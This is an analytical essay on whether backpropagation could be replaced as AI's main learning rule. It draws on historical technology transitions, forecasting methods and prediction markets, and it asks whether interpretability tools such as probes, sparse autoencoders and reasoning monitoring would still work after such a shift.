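Electric motors made it possible to remove a factory's drive shafts, but owners took a long time to do so. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and keep most of the factory running when one part broke down. An engineer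 who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had needed several times as much power.

Those reports came from enthusiasts, but later evidence is consistent with them. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina and finds that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

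The economist Paul David made the long delay famous. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how he used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. David and Wright argue that the start was slow mainly because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. An owner could add motors to an old building, but getting the full benefit usually meant putting up a new one. Cheap electricity from regional power companies also arrived only after about 1914. In the 1920s, when many firms were investing in new plants, manufacturing output grew by more than 5% a year relative to the labour and capital used, up from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades. David and Wright attribute part of this surge to changes in the labour market.

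The delay is a reasonable warning for learning rules that need new chips, but a poor guide to rules that run on existing ones.

Much of the old technology also survived. Factories kept their looms and presses, and many kept their steam engines too, but used them to generate electricity. Between 1899 and 1909, steam's share of manufacturers' own generating capacity rose from less than 10% to 71%.

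### Vacuum tubes and transistors

A vacuum tube amplifies or switches signals by controlling an electric current inside an airless glass bulb. A transistor does the same in a small piece of semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper. Bell Laboratories first demonstrated one in late 1947, according to *Electronics Technology*, a chapter of a US government report on the industry.

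Early transistors were worse than vacuum tubes in some ways. According to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999), a transistor cost $20 and a tube $1, and TRADIC, the first computer built without tubes, was slightly slower than the tube computers of its day. But TRADIC ran on less than 100 watts, a twentieth of the power a comparable tube computer needed, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 14th*.

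The first buyers of transistors were willing to pay extra for low power use and small size. The US government bought 38% of the country's semiconductor shipments in 1955, according to the website History of Computer Communications, and makers of hearing aids and pocket radios were also early customers. These sales gave manufacturers time to improve quality and reduce costs. By 1960, 13 years after the first demonstration of a transistor, all new computer designs used transistors throughout, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*.

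The change took longer in consumer products. In 1956 Americans bought 13 million transistors and 464 million tubes, and tubes were still far ahead in 1959. In 1966 American producers shipped 706 million transistors and 361 million receiving tubes, the kind used in radios and televisions, according to the United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971). The two were nearly equal in value, at $463 million and $444 million. Transistors overtook tubes in unit sales between 1959 and 1966, 12 to 19 years after the transistor was first demonstrated.

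Forecasts made during the change from tubes to transistors were wrong in both directions. Gernsback (1957), in *Transistor Growth*, reported an industry forecast that 125 million transistors would be sold in 1959, but Television Digest (1960) gives the actual figure as 82.3 million. Gernsback, who published a popular electronics magazine, also thought that transistors would not replace tubes "any more than television will ever supplant radio". His reasons were sensible at the time. For example, transistors were expensive, and saving space inside a television was pointless when the picture tube was so large. Transistors eventually replaced nearly all other tubes, though the picture tube lasted decades longer.

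Much of the engineers' knowledge carried over because they could still build circuits from separate components. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* describes the early transistor as the final stage of this tradition. The larger break came with the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

### Gallium arsenide and silicon

Electrons move about five times as fast through gallium arsenide as through silicon, so in the 1980s many engineers expected it to make computers faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* (1989) reported a forecast that sales of digital gallium arsenide chips would rise from $127 million in 1989 to $656 million in 1993. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, was using the material for all the logic in the Cray-3, which the magazine expected to be the most powerful computer in the world. According to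 the IT History Society's *Cray-3* (2015), Cray's company delivered only one Cray-3, was never paid for it, and went bankrupt before finishing the next model.

A US government review of one chip maker, *Vitesse Semiconductor Corporation*, explains what went wrong with gallium arsenide. The material cost up to ten times as much as silicon in the early years, and its chips drew power even when idle. The extra wiring for this power left room for fewer transistors, so engineers needed several chips to match one silicon chip, and signals lost time travelling between them. For example, if a silicon chip took 10 nanoseconds to do a calculation, gallium arsenide chips might do it in 2 nanoseconds but spend another 6 passing signals between chips, which would reduce a fivefold speed advantage to 1.25-fold. Engineers had also spent years refining silicon designs and factories, and they kept doing so.

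The transistor had also started out expensive and dependent on military buyers. But in a complete machine its advantages in size and power grew, because a computer contains thousands of switches, whereas gallium arsenide lost much of its speed advantage. Learning rules can lose an advantage in the same way. On ordinary chips, for example, predictive coding's slow settling process outweighs the benefit of its local updates.

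Vitesse planned to build a fast processor, but its main customer ran into financial trouble, and the processor's software would have cost up to $30 million. The company turned to communications chips, which came to provide about 80% of its revenue, and chips for testing equipment. The test chips had to be faster than the chips they tested, so gallium arsenide's speed was worth paying for. Intel tested every Pentium processor, which was made of silicon, on equipment containing Vitesse's gallium arsenide chips. A review published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, had predicted that most systems would use gallium arsenide alongside silicon.

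### Two changes within AI

Before 2012, most image-recognition systems worked in two stages. Researchers wrote procedures that measured features of a picture, such as the directions of its edges, and a classifier then learned which combinations of features went with which label. Many classifiers were kernel methods, which compare a new example with stored ones using a formula for similarity. Kernel methods were popular partly because training them usually had a single best solution, whereas training a neural network could get stuck on a worse one.

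In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the deep network from Krizhevsky and colleagues made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Most teams entered deep networks the following year. A very large labelled dataset and graphics chips fast enough to train networks on it triggered the change. Researchers kept the data, the tests and the basic form of the final classifier, a weighted sum of features, but the new networks learned the features from the data, so years of work on hand-designed features lost most of its value.

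The transformer's advantage in accuracy was much smaller. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" reported a score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, about 2 points above the best earlier systems. But during training a transformer could process all the words in a sentence at once, while recurrent networks processed them one at a time, so it made much better use of graphics chips and was easier to train at larger sizes. By about 2019, most leading language models were transformers. They kept earlier methods for representing words as lists of numbers, as well as the attention mechanism, which researchers had already added to recurrent networks.

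Researchers could switch quickly in both cases because they already had suitable chips and could check the results on public tests. These cases are good evidence that AI researchers will abandon a familiar design within a couple of years when another clearly works better. But they kept backpropagation both times, and it was part of the winning system in 2012.

### Two ways to solve a linear program

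A linear program is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum within limits. An example is maximising 3x + 2y when x and y can't be negative, x is at most 3, and x + y is at most 4. The allowed points form a shape with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). For a shape like this, at least one corner is always a best point.

The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the value improves. Here it can start at (0, 0), where the value is 0, then move to (3, 0), where it is 9, and to (3, 1), where it is 11. It stops there because both neighbouring corners have lower values.

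Interior-point methods go through the inside of the shape. One family, called barrier methods, adds terms that become very negative near the edges:

3x + 2y + μ × [log x + log y + log(3 − x) + log(4 − x − y)]

The number μ sets the strength of the barrier. When μ is 1, the best point is about (1.92, 1.69), well inside the shape. When μ is 0.1, it is about (2.89, 1.06). As μ shrinks towards zero, the point approaches the corner at (3, 1).

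Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, traces the modern rivalry between the simplex algorithm and interior-point methods to 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method that was fast in both theory and practice. Many people then thought that the simplex algorithm, after nearly 40 years of work, had little room left to improve. AT&T largely failed to sell a system based on Karmarkar's method, but researchers connected his work to older barrier methods and had good software by about 1991.

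The competition also revived work on the simplex algorithm. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms alone made one leading program about 3,300 times as fast, counting the fastest of three methods on each problem. Better computers multiplied its speed by another 1,600. According to 2015 slides from the software company Gurobi, the simplex algorithm "unexpectedly kept pace" with the barrier methods.

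Neither method has replaced the other because each has strengths the other lacks. Barrier methods are increasingly the better choice for large problems solved from scratch, since many processor cores can share the work. But they stop close to a corner instead of exactly on it, so commercial programs finish with a step that is essentially the simplex algorithm. The simplex algorithm is also better for solving a long series of similar problems, because it can start each one from the previous answer. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* still lists the two as the most commonly used methods.

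### How the six cases compare

| Change | Trigger | Advantage when users switched | Years from demonstration to majority use | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features to deep networks | Large dataset and graphics chips | 42% fewer errors | 1 from the 2012 contest, 27 from the 1986 paper on backpropagation | Data, tests, form of the final classifier |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Training on all positions at once | About 2 points in translation, with faster training | About 2 | Attention, word representations, backpropagation |
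| Vacuum tubes to transistors | Military demand, then better manufacturing | About a twentieth of the power in an early computer | 13 for new computers, 12 to 19 for all unit sales | Circuits built from separate components |
| Steam power to electric motors | Cheaper electricity and new factories | 20% to 25% less coal, often 20% to 30% more output | About 36 | Production machines, steam engines for generating electricity |
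| Simplex algorithm and interior-point methods | Karmarkar's method of 1984 | Depends on the problem | No takeover | Each other's techniques |
| Silicon to gallium arsenide | Faster electrons and military funding | Fivefold in electron speed, much of it lost in complete computers | Never | Equipment for making silicon chips |

How long a new technology took to spread depended more on the cost of replacing existing equipment than on the size of its advantage. Electric motors raised output a great deal but took 36 years to spread, while transformers scored only slightly higher than earlier models and took about two. A learning rule that ran on today's chips and clearly beat backpropagation would probably spread about as fast as the transformer did.

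It is much harder to say when such a rule will appear. How long a replacement seems to take depends on the starting date, as the first row of the table shows. Deep networks seem to have succeeded suddenly if we count from the contest they won, but very slowly if we count from 1986. Some rivals to backpropagation are also old. If Kolen and Pollack's 1994 idea for matching feedback weights ever took over, a historian could say the change took a few years or several decades.

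### Is backpropagation more like a device or a procedure?

A device can be replaced when another material or physical effect does the same job far better. By the time *Electronics Technology* appeared, semiconductor devices were at least ten times better than tubes on almost every measure. Backpropagation, however, is a mathematical procedure, and computing the gradient on an ordinary chip cannot be improved as much, because dropping the backward pass would save at most two thirds of the arithmetic.

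A procedure can still be replaced completely, as happened after Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform in 1965. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies and gives the same result as the direct calculation, but it takes roughly n log₂ n operations for n measurements instead of about n². For a million measurements, that is about 50,000 times fewer operations, so almost nobody uses the direct calculation for large signals. Backpropagation is more like the fast version, since it takes far less computation than adjusting one weight at a time.

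The simplex algorithm is a better comparison for backpropagation's current rivals. Several of them, including SOLO and GrAPE, already work in combination with backpropagation. Coexistence of this kind seems more likely than complete replacement, but the comparison is only a rough guide because there are so few examples of competing procedures.

The comparison fails in one important way, because two learning rules can produce networks of different quality from the same data. Methods for solving a linear program reach equally good answers, so users care mainly about speed and reliability and can choose a different method for each problem. A learning rule that needed more arithmetic could still replace backpropagation entirely if its networks were clearly better, much as deep networks beat hand-designed features by making fewer mistakes. No rival to backpropagation has produced a clearly better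 large model.

The analogy with devices still applies to the hardware a procedure runs on, because new hardware can change which procedure is best. Barrier methods gained on the simplex algorithm when chip makers began adding more cores instead of making each core much faster. A move to training on analog or optical hardware could similarly push developers away from backpropagation, even if nobody had found a better procedure for digital chips.

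### The challengers nobody remembers

In four of the six cases, the challenger won. This is almost no evidence of how often challengers win, because people mostly remember the technologies that changed the world and the ones they replaced. Suppose 100 technologies challenge an established one and 10 succeed. If historians write about all 10 successes and only 5 of the failures, a reader will find 10 successes in 15 cases and conclude that challengers usually win, when only 10% do.

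Old forecasts are a good place to find forgotten failures. Gernsback wrote that the transistor's successor, an "atomic transistor" powered by its own radioactivity, was "bound to follow". *Electronics Technology* lists bubble memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic regions, next to transistors and integrated circuits as a technology already in limited production. Few people outside the industry have heard of either. Gallium arsenide is better remembered than most failures because a famous designer and the US military spent so much on it.

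The same bias affects the delays in the table. The table lists delays only for challengers that eventually won, and nobody can tell in advance whether one that hasn't won after 20 years will win in its 26th year or never. In 2005, a list of failed challengers in image recognition could easily have included neural networks.

A fairer way to sample would be to track every entry on a list made before the outcome was known. Al Mubasher and Awad's survey could be that list for learning rules. Even if one of the alternatives it lists becomes dominant, most of the others will probably be as obscure in 2060 as bubble memory is now.

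## How forecasters put numbers on a shift

Nobody has kept a fair list of past challengers to backpropagation, so forecasters can't calculate the odds that one will replace it directly from history. Instead, they have used a rule based only on a technology's age, prediction markets, surveys, and estimates that split the question into steps. Most of the published figures are about deep learning or the transformer, and the few about backpropagation itself come from a handful of people.

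### A forecast from age alone

Suppose a technology will last T years in total, and an observer looks at it after t years. If the observer has arrived at a random moment, the share of its life that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The technology ends within the next s years if T is at most t + s, which means that t/T is at least t/(t + s). So

chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

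Lindy's Law is the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In one version, a technology that has lasted 10 years has a 50% chance of ending within the next 10 and a 75% chance of ending within the next 30.

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's Law in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to estimate how soon to expect another AI advance as big as the transformer, which was nine years old, or deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010. Under this rule, the chance of such an advance within s years is s/(t + s), where t is the age of the earlier one. The chance reaches 50% when the wait equals that age, which is nine years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. It reaches 25% after a third of that age, which is three years for the first and a little over five for the second. Waiting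 half the nine-year median gives a chance of 4.5/13.5, or 33%, rather than 25%.

The rule spreads its probability so widely that reaching 90% takes nine times the age, or 81 years for an advance like the transformer, and the average wait is infinite. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will increasingly help them.

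### Choosing a start date for backpropagation

The same rule gives very different answers for backpropagation, depending on when its life began:

| Start date | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | 56 | 15% |
| 1986, the paper that made it widely known | 40 | 20% |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 38% |
| 2013, the field's move to deep learning | 13 | 43% |

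The last date, 2013, is the first year of the shift according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers responded to the rise of deep learning.

The start date matters so much because age is the rule's only input. The right date is when the thing that would end began. Researchers will probably still use backpropagation for something in 2036, just as they still use the simplex algorithm, but displacement would end backpropagation's dominance of the leading AI systems. That dominance began only around 2012 or 2013, so the later dates fit the question better.

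However, the rule works badly for a technology that became dominant recently. In 2014, a forecaster who used 2013 as the start date would have given a 92% chance that backpropagation would lose its dominance by 2026. A start date of 1986 would have given 30%. One outcome can't prove the 92% forecast wrong, but it was far too high for anyone who knew how weak the competition was. The rule is meant for people who know only a technology's age. Today's forecasters also know that no rival has trained a leading model, which is a good reason to go well below 43%.

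Alexander's own figures are for the arrival of a comparable advance, which need not replace backpropagation. Alexander's list of landmarks since 2010 includes the transformer, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and developers used backpropagation for all three.

If something has never happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it happens on the next one as 1/(n + 2). Four landmarks since 2010, counting modern deep learning itself, have left backpropagation in place, so the chance that the next one displaces it is about one in six. The chance of an advance like the transformer by 2036 is 10/19, or 53%. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 9% for the chance that such an advance arrives by 2036 and displaces backpropagation. Several advances could arrive by then, which would raise the figure, but four cases are very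 little evidence.

### Prediction markets

The best-known forecast is about deep learning as a whole. Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Around October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, so a minority gave much lower figures. An AGI that learned by Forward-Forward or random search could still count as deep learning, so even a forecast of 100% would be little evidence about the future of backpropagation.

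A closer match is the question *By the time we reach AGI, will backpropagation be used in its weights optimization?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. In October 2025 the price implied a 74% chance of yes. The answer is yes if the algorithm that sets the AGI's weights "involves backpropagation", including "a modified or evolved version" that keeps backpropagation's global error signals and chain rule. Evolution strategies and predictive coding with local errors count as no.

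The remaining 26% is not the chance of displacement by 2036, because the question has no deadline other than AGI. It also resolves as yes even if backpropagation does only a small part of the training, so it could resolve as yes after displacement. Only seven people had traded on the question.

The other market on the learning rule is Manifold's *Is the brain's learning algorithm superior to backpropogation?*, at 80%. It resolves yes if, before 2033, a system that learns as the brain does beats the best backpropagation result on a major benchmark or matches it with less than half the computation. A win on ImageNet would be enough, though that is far from training a leading model. If nobody has worked out the brain's algorithm, the question resolves as ambiguous, so the 80% is conditional on someone having done so. The forecast comes from three people.

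Markets on the transformer have attracted more interest. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* follows a bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a transformer-like model will still lead on most language tasks on January 1, 2027. Metaculus has a question on the same bet, and its 16 forecasters gave 90%, compared with 64% on Manifold. The two figures may date from different months, but a gap of 26 points on one bet is a warning against taking any of these prices too literally. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer after deciding that researchers would "mostly abandon architecture search" and work on reinforcement learning instead. Two smaller markets are Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* and Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*

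| Event | Probability | Forecasters | About the learning rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI is based on deep learning | 95% | 267 | No |
| Backpropagation helps set the AGI's weights | 74% | 7 | Yes |
| Brain's algorithm beats backpropagation before 2033 | 80% | 3 | Yes |
| First AGI is a transformer | 51% | not given | No |
| Transformers lose their dominance before 2028 | 15% | 6 | No |
| Transformers still lead on language in January 2027 | 64% | 129 | No |

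The three AGI figures are at least consistent with each other. Nearly every transformer learns by backpropagation, and nearly every network that learns by backpropagation counts as deep learning, so the probability should rise from transformers (51%) to backpropagation (74%) to deep learning (95%), as it does. Taken at face value, the last two figures imply about a 21% chance of an AGI that uses deep learning without backpropagation. That is surprisingly high given how backpropagation's rivals have performed, and with so few traders it may reflect one or two people's opinions.

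### Surveys of researchers

Over three quarters of respondents to a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them working in academia and 53% in North America. The question covers current methods as a whole, so someone who wanted better memory, a new architecture or an added system of logical rules could agree with the majority and still expect models to be trained by backpropagation.

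The survey's questions on embodied AI, which learns through a body in a physical environment, were a little closer to the topic of learning rules. Only 31% of participants chose to answer them, and AAAI (2025) reports that 35% of those who did thought artificial evolution was a promising route to embodied AI. But evolution can change a robot's design as well as its weights.

Older results show that such surveys can badly miss a shift. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a survey from before 2014 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, and 32.5% chose methods "currently completely unknown". At the time, deep networks were about to take over the field or had just begun to. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*,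 most machine learning researchers had failed to anticipate this because they thought deep networks needed too much computation and lacked theoretical elegance. Today's objections to random search are similar, which is a reason not to put its chances at zero, though many methods that looked impractical in 2010 are still impractical.

Forecasting panels have more recently underestimated the pace of AI. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three, but the experts had still expected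 a score of 33% to take five years. It's unclear which way this error should move a forecast about backpropagation, because faster progress helps the search for rivals but also shows how well the existing method is doing.

### What named experts have said

Few experts have made a clear prediction about the learning rule. Q Labs wrote in October 2026 that "replacing backprop with a much better credit assignment algorithm is inevitable". It gave no date, so the claim is compatible with a 1% chance of this happening by 2036. O'Reilly, by contrast, writes that "nothing else even comes close" to backpropagation as a basis for human-level learning. Q Labs could agree with that, because it is a judgement about what exists in 2026.

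The best-known critics of current AI mostly object to something other than deep learning trained by backpropagation. Yann LeCun said in February 2025 that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs", but he expects it to come from deep learning. According to Alexander, Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with other ideas. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, who bets on "another new architecture" that improves on transformers as much as they improved on earlier recurrent networks. All three could be right without any change to backpropagation.

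The stronger 2023 prediction in *For the Record* was that the first superintelligence would contain no deep learning. One reader put the chance of this below 15%. Another reader expected any intelligent system to contain something that looks like gradient descent in networks, then added "not necessarily backprop, though".

Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call predicting paradigm shifts "near impossible" in *From AGI to ASI*. They distinguish these shifts, such as "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", from evolutions of the current paradigm, such as longer memory and continual learning. They still expect shifts to come mainly when developers can no longer improve the current paradigm.

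### A forecast in three steps

Forecasters can make their disagreements easier to see by splitting the question. For displacement by 2036, a rival has to match backpropagation at the scale of the leading models, its advantage has to justify switching, and the leading laboratories have to switch in time. The chance of all three is

P(match) × P(advantage, given a match) × P(switch, given both)

The inputs below are illustrative:

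| Step | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| A rival matches backpropagation at frontier scale | 15% | 60% |
| Its advantage justifies switching | 25% | 60% |
| Laboratories switch in time | 50% | 80% |
| Displacement by 2036 | about 2% | about 29% |

The optimist's answer is about 15 times the sceptic's, and the largest part of the gap comes from the first row. If the sceptic changed only the chance of a match, raising it to 60%, the total would go from 2% to 7.5%. If the sceptic instead accepted only the optimist's view of the advantage, the total would be 4.5%, and accepting only the view of switching would make it 3%.

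A sceptic can defend a 15% chance of a match by pointing to scale. SOLO came close to backpropagation with 2 billion weights, but leading models have about 500 times as many. Dust's compute requirement would have to fall by several orders of magnitude. *The Price of Locality* attributes the weakness of current Forward-Forward methods to their structure, though that doesn't rule out better local rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If this continues and a rival takes three years to reach the scale of today's largest runs, the largest runs by then will use 64 times as much computation.

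An optimist would reply that SOLO's gap narrowed as its models grew, and that training without backpropagation became thousands of times faster within days during the Noise contest. Much of this case depends on block-wise methods such as SOLO. An optimist who doesn't count them as a replacement might cut the chance of a match from 60% to 30%, which would halve the final estimate to about 14%.

The advantage also has to be large compared with ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues say that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year over the last decade, and they cite an estimate of sixfold a year for modern models. Dropping the backward pass could cut computation by at most a factor of three, which equals seven to twelve months of progress at those rates. Developers would still want that saving, because it would add to other improvements,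 but not if switching set them back by a year. A rival method would probably also need to offer another benefit, such as better models from the same data or training across slow connections.

Laboratories are under little pressure to switch now. Alexander argues that they "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while scaling up language models still improves results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes new data from OpenAI as evidence that it does. Alexander expects that if progress stalled, there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had.

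The field looks more likely to switch in time if the other two conditions hold, because at least one large developer must already have been interested enough to pay for a training run at frontier scale. Alexander notes that laboratories spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. The main risk is a late start, because displacement must last two consecutive years. A learning rule first shown to work in 2035 would miss a 2036 deadline even if it spread as quickly as the transformer did.

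Multiplying steps can mislead in two ways. One is that it can leave out other routes to a shift. For example, developers might adopt analog hardware that can't run backpropagation, even though its models are slightly worse. If the sceptic gives such routes another 1%, the total rises from about 2% to about 3%.

The other is averaging the inputs instead of the answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the sceptic's inputs are right and a 25% chance that the optimist's are. Averaging the two final answers with those weights gives about 9%, while averaging each input first and then multiplying gives only 5%. Averaging the answers is correct here because the inputs go together. If the optimist is right that a match is likely, the optimist is also right about the advantage and the switch.

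### Has AI already sped up the search?

All of these estimates could change if AI takes over much of the research. Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026) published measurements of how well OpenAI's models, after pretraining, predict unseen text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) analysed the results for the evaluation group METR. The logarithm of perplexity (lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

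AI researchers may not be the cause, and the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements its human researchers had saved up, and then used its existing computing power for several larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It fits the timing well, and it would mean that the recent rate won't last.

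Other evidence suggests that better algorithms matter a lot, whoever finds them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computation. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly with AI's help.

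"Training algorithms" covers far more than the learning rule. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes that add up. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also uses backpropagation. No public evidence suggests that a new learning rule caused the acceleration of 2026.

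### Before or after AI outperforms human researchers

Learning rules are a good subject for automated research. Genewein and colleagues think AI that improves itself could stall for lack of reliable ways to judge the results, but a learning rule has a clear measure of success, the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. AI can also write the specialised code that rivals to backpropagation lack. It would still need to run large experiments, because a rule that works on a small model has to be tested on a big one. The same AI systems would also be improving backpropagation.

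The age rule gives a rough estimate of how faster research would affect timing. Suppose research stays at its present pace until 2030 and then runs three times as fast. The ten years to 2036 would contain 4 + 6 × 3 = 22 years of research at today's pace. With backpropagation dated from 1986, the chance that it ends by 2036 rises from 20% to 22/62, or 35%. This assumes that faster research shortens a technology's remaining life proportionally, which may be wrong if most of the effort goes into improving backpropagation.

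It therefore makes sense to forecast two events separately, a shift before AI outperforms human researchers and a shift after. Take the sceptic's 2% as the chance over ten years of human research, with 1% of it in the first five. Suppose that if AI overtakes human researchers in 2031, the chance of displacement in the next five years is 15%. A forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of overtaking them by then gets

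0.5 × (1% + 15%) + 0.5 × 2% = 9%

Of those nine points, 7.5 come from shifts that happen after AI has overtaken human researchers. If the chance of AI doing so by 2031 is only 10%, the total falls to about 3%. The 15% is a guess, and forecasters have much less evidence for it than for the rest of the calculation, because it concerns research by systems that don't exist yet.

Forecasts of when AI will reach that point vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of 2030 is much earlier.

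The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could overtake human machine learning researchers years before it met that standard, so the panel's dates are probably too late for this purpose.

Policy could also affect the timing. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that if governments or companies limited pretraining, laboratories might spend the time finding better ways to train. A limit on computation would raise the value of any learning rule that got more from each operation. It would do less for methods that need a lot of computation, such as Dust.

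## Would interpretability methods still work?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Developers increasingly use it to check models for dangerous behaviour, so it matters whether a shift would make the existing tools useless. Most tools examine a finished network and would run on a transformer trained by another rule with few changes. New hardware or continual learning would cause more trouble. Even a tool that still runs can produce wrong results if the network stores information differently.

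### What each method needs

Many methods need only activations that researchers can record. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a network's activations. Developers have started to use simple probes in some of their products, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

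A sparse autoencoder finds patterns that nobody has labelled in advance. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and the model's individual units are hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second, very wide network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations using only a few of its own units at a time. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model described what each autoencoder unit responds to, and another checked whether the description predicted the unit's activity on new text.

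Steering means altering a network's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern, to see how its behaviour changes. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites recent work on steerable features in models that control robots.

Other methods need gradients. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output, measured by the gradient of the output with respect to that part. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses one to explain a spiking network that detects financial fraud. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, often by comparing the example's gradient with the gradient for that output.

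Circuit analysis traces how parts of a network work together on a task, and it depends on knowing the architecture. In a standard transformer, each position divides its attention among other positions in shares that add up to 1, so researchers can see where a layer gets its information. The same survey cites a 2025 method for finding and editing circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this approach but warns that it may be fragile.

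### Which methods would still run

| Method | Same transformer, another learning rule | Spiking network | Analog device | Weights that keep changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering | Unchanged, because the activations are the same kind of numbers | Need rebuilding to handle pulses over time | Need rebuilding for each device, and fail where nobody can read or change the signals | Need repeated refitting, because the activations drift |
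| Saliency maps | Unchanged if the network is differentiable | Need rebuilding, because a pulse has no usable slope | Fail on the device, but run on a digital model of it | Unchanged, if researchers use the current weights |
| Influence methods | Need rebuilding if updates don't follow the gradient | Need rebuilding, for the same reason as saliency maps | Fail without a good digital model and a training record | Need rebuilding to cover everything learned in use |
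| Circuit analysis of attention | Unchanged | Needs rebuilding if attention works differently | Fails without detailed internal readings | Runs, but researchers must recheck each circuit |
| Reading written reasoning | Unchanged | Unchanged if the model reasons in text | Unchanged if the model reasons in text | Unchanged for text, but fails for memories stored as numbers |

Gradient methods would still work after a change of learning rule, because researchers can run a backward pass on a network trained without one. In the two-weight network from the first section, the slope of the output with respect to the input is 0.5 × 2 = 1, whatever rule set the weights. The exceptions are networks with hard steps, such as EGGROLL's integer-only language model, where researchers could instead change one part of the input at a time and measure the effect. A text of 1,000 tokens would take about 1,000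 extra forward passes, which is far too slow for training but practical for studying a single answer.

Influence methods are less certain to still work because they rely on assumptions about training. They might work roughly for Dust, whose updates approximate the gradient, but probably less well for a network trained by Forward-Forward, which doesn't follow the gradient of a final loss.

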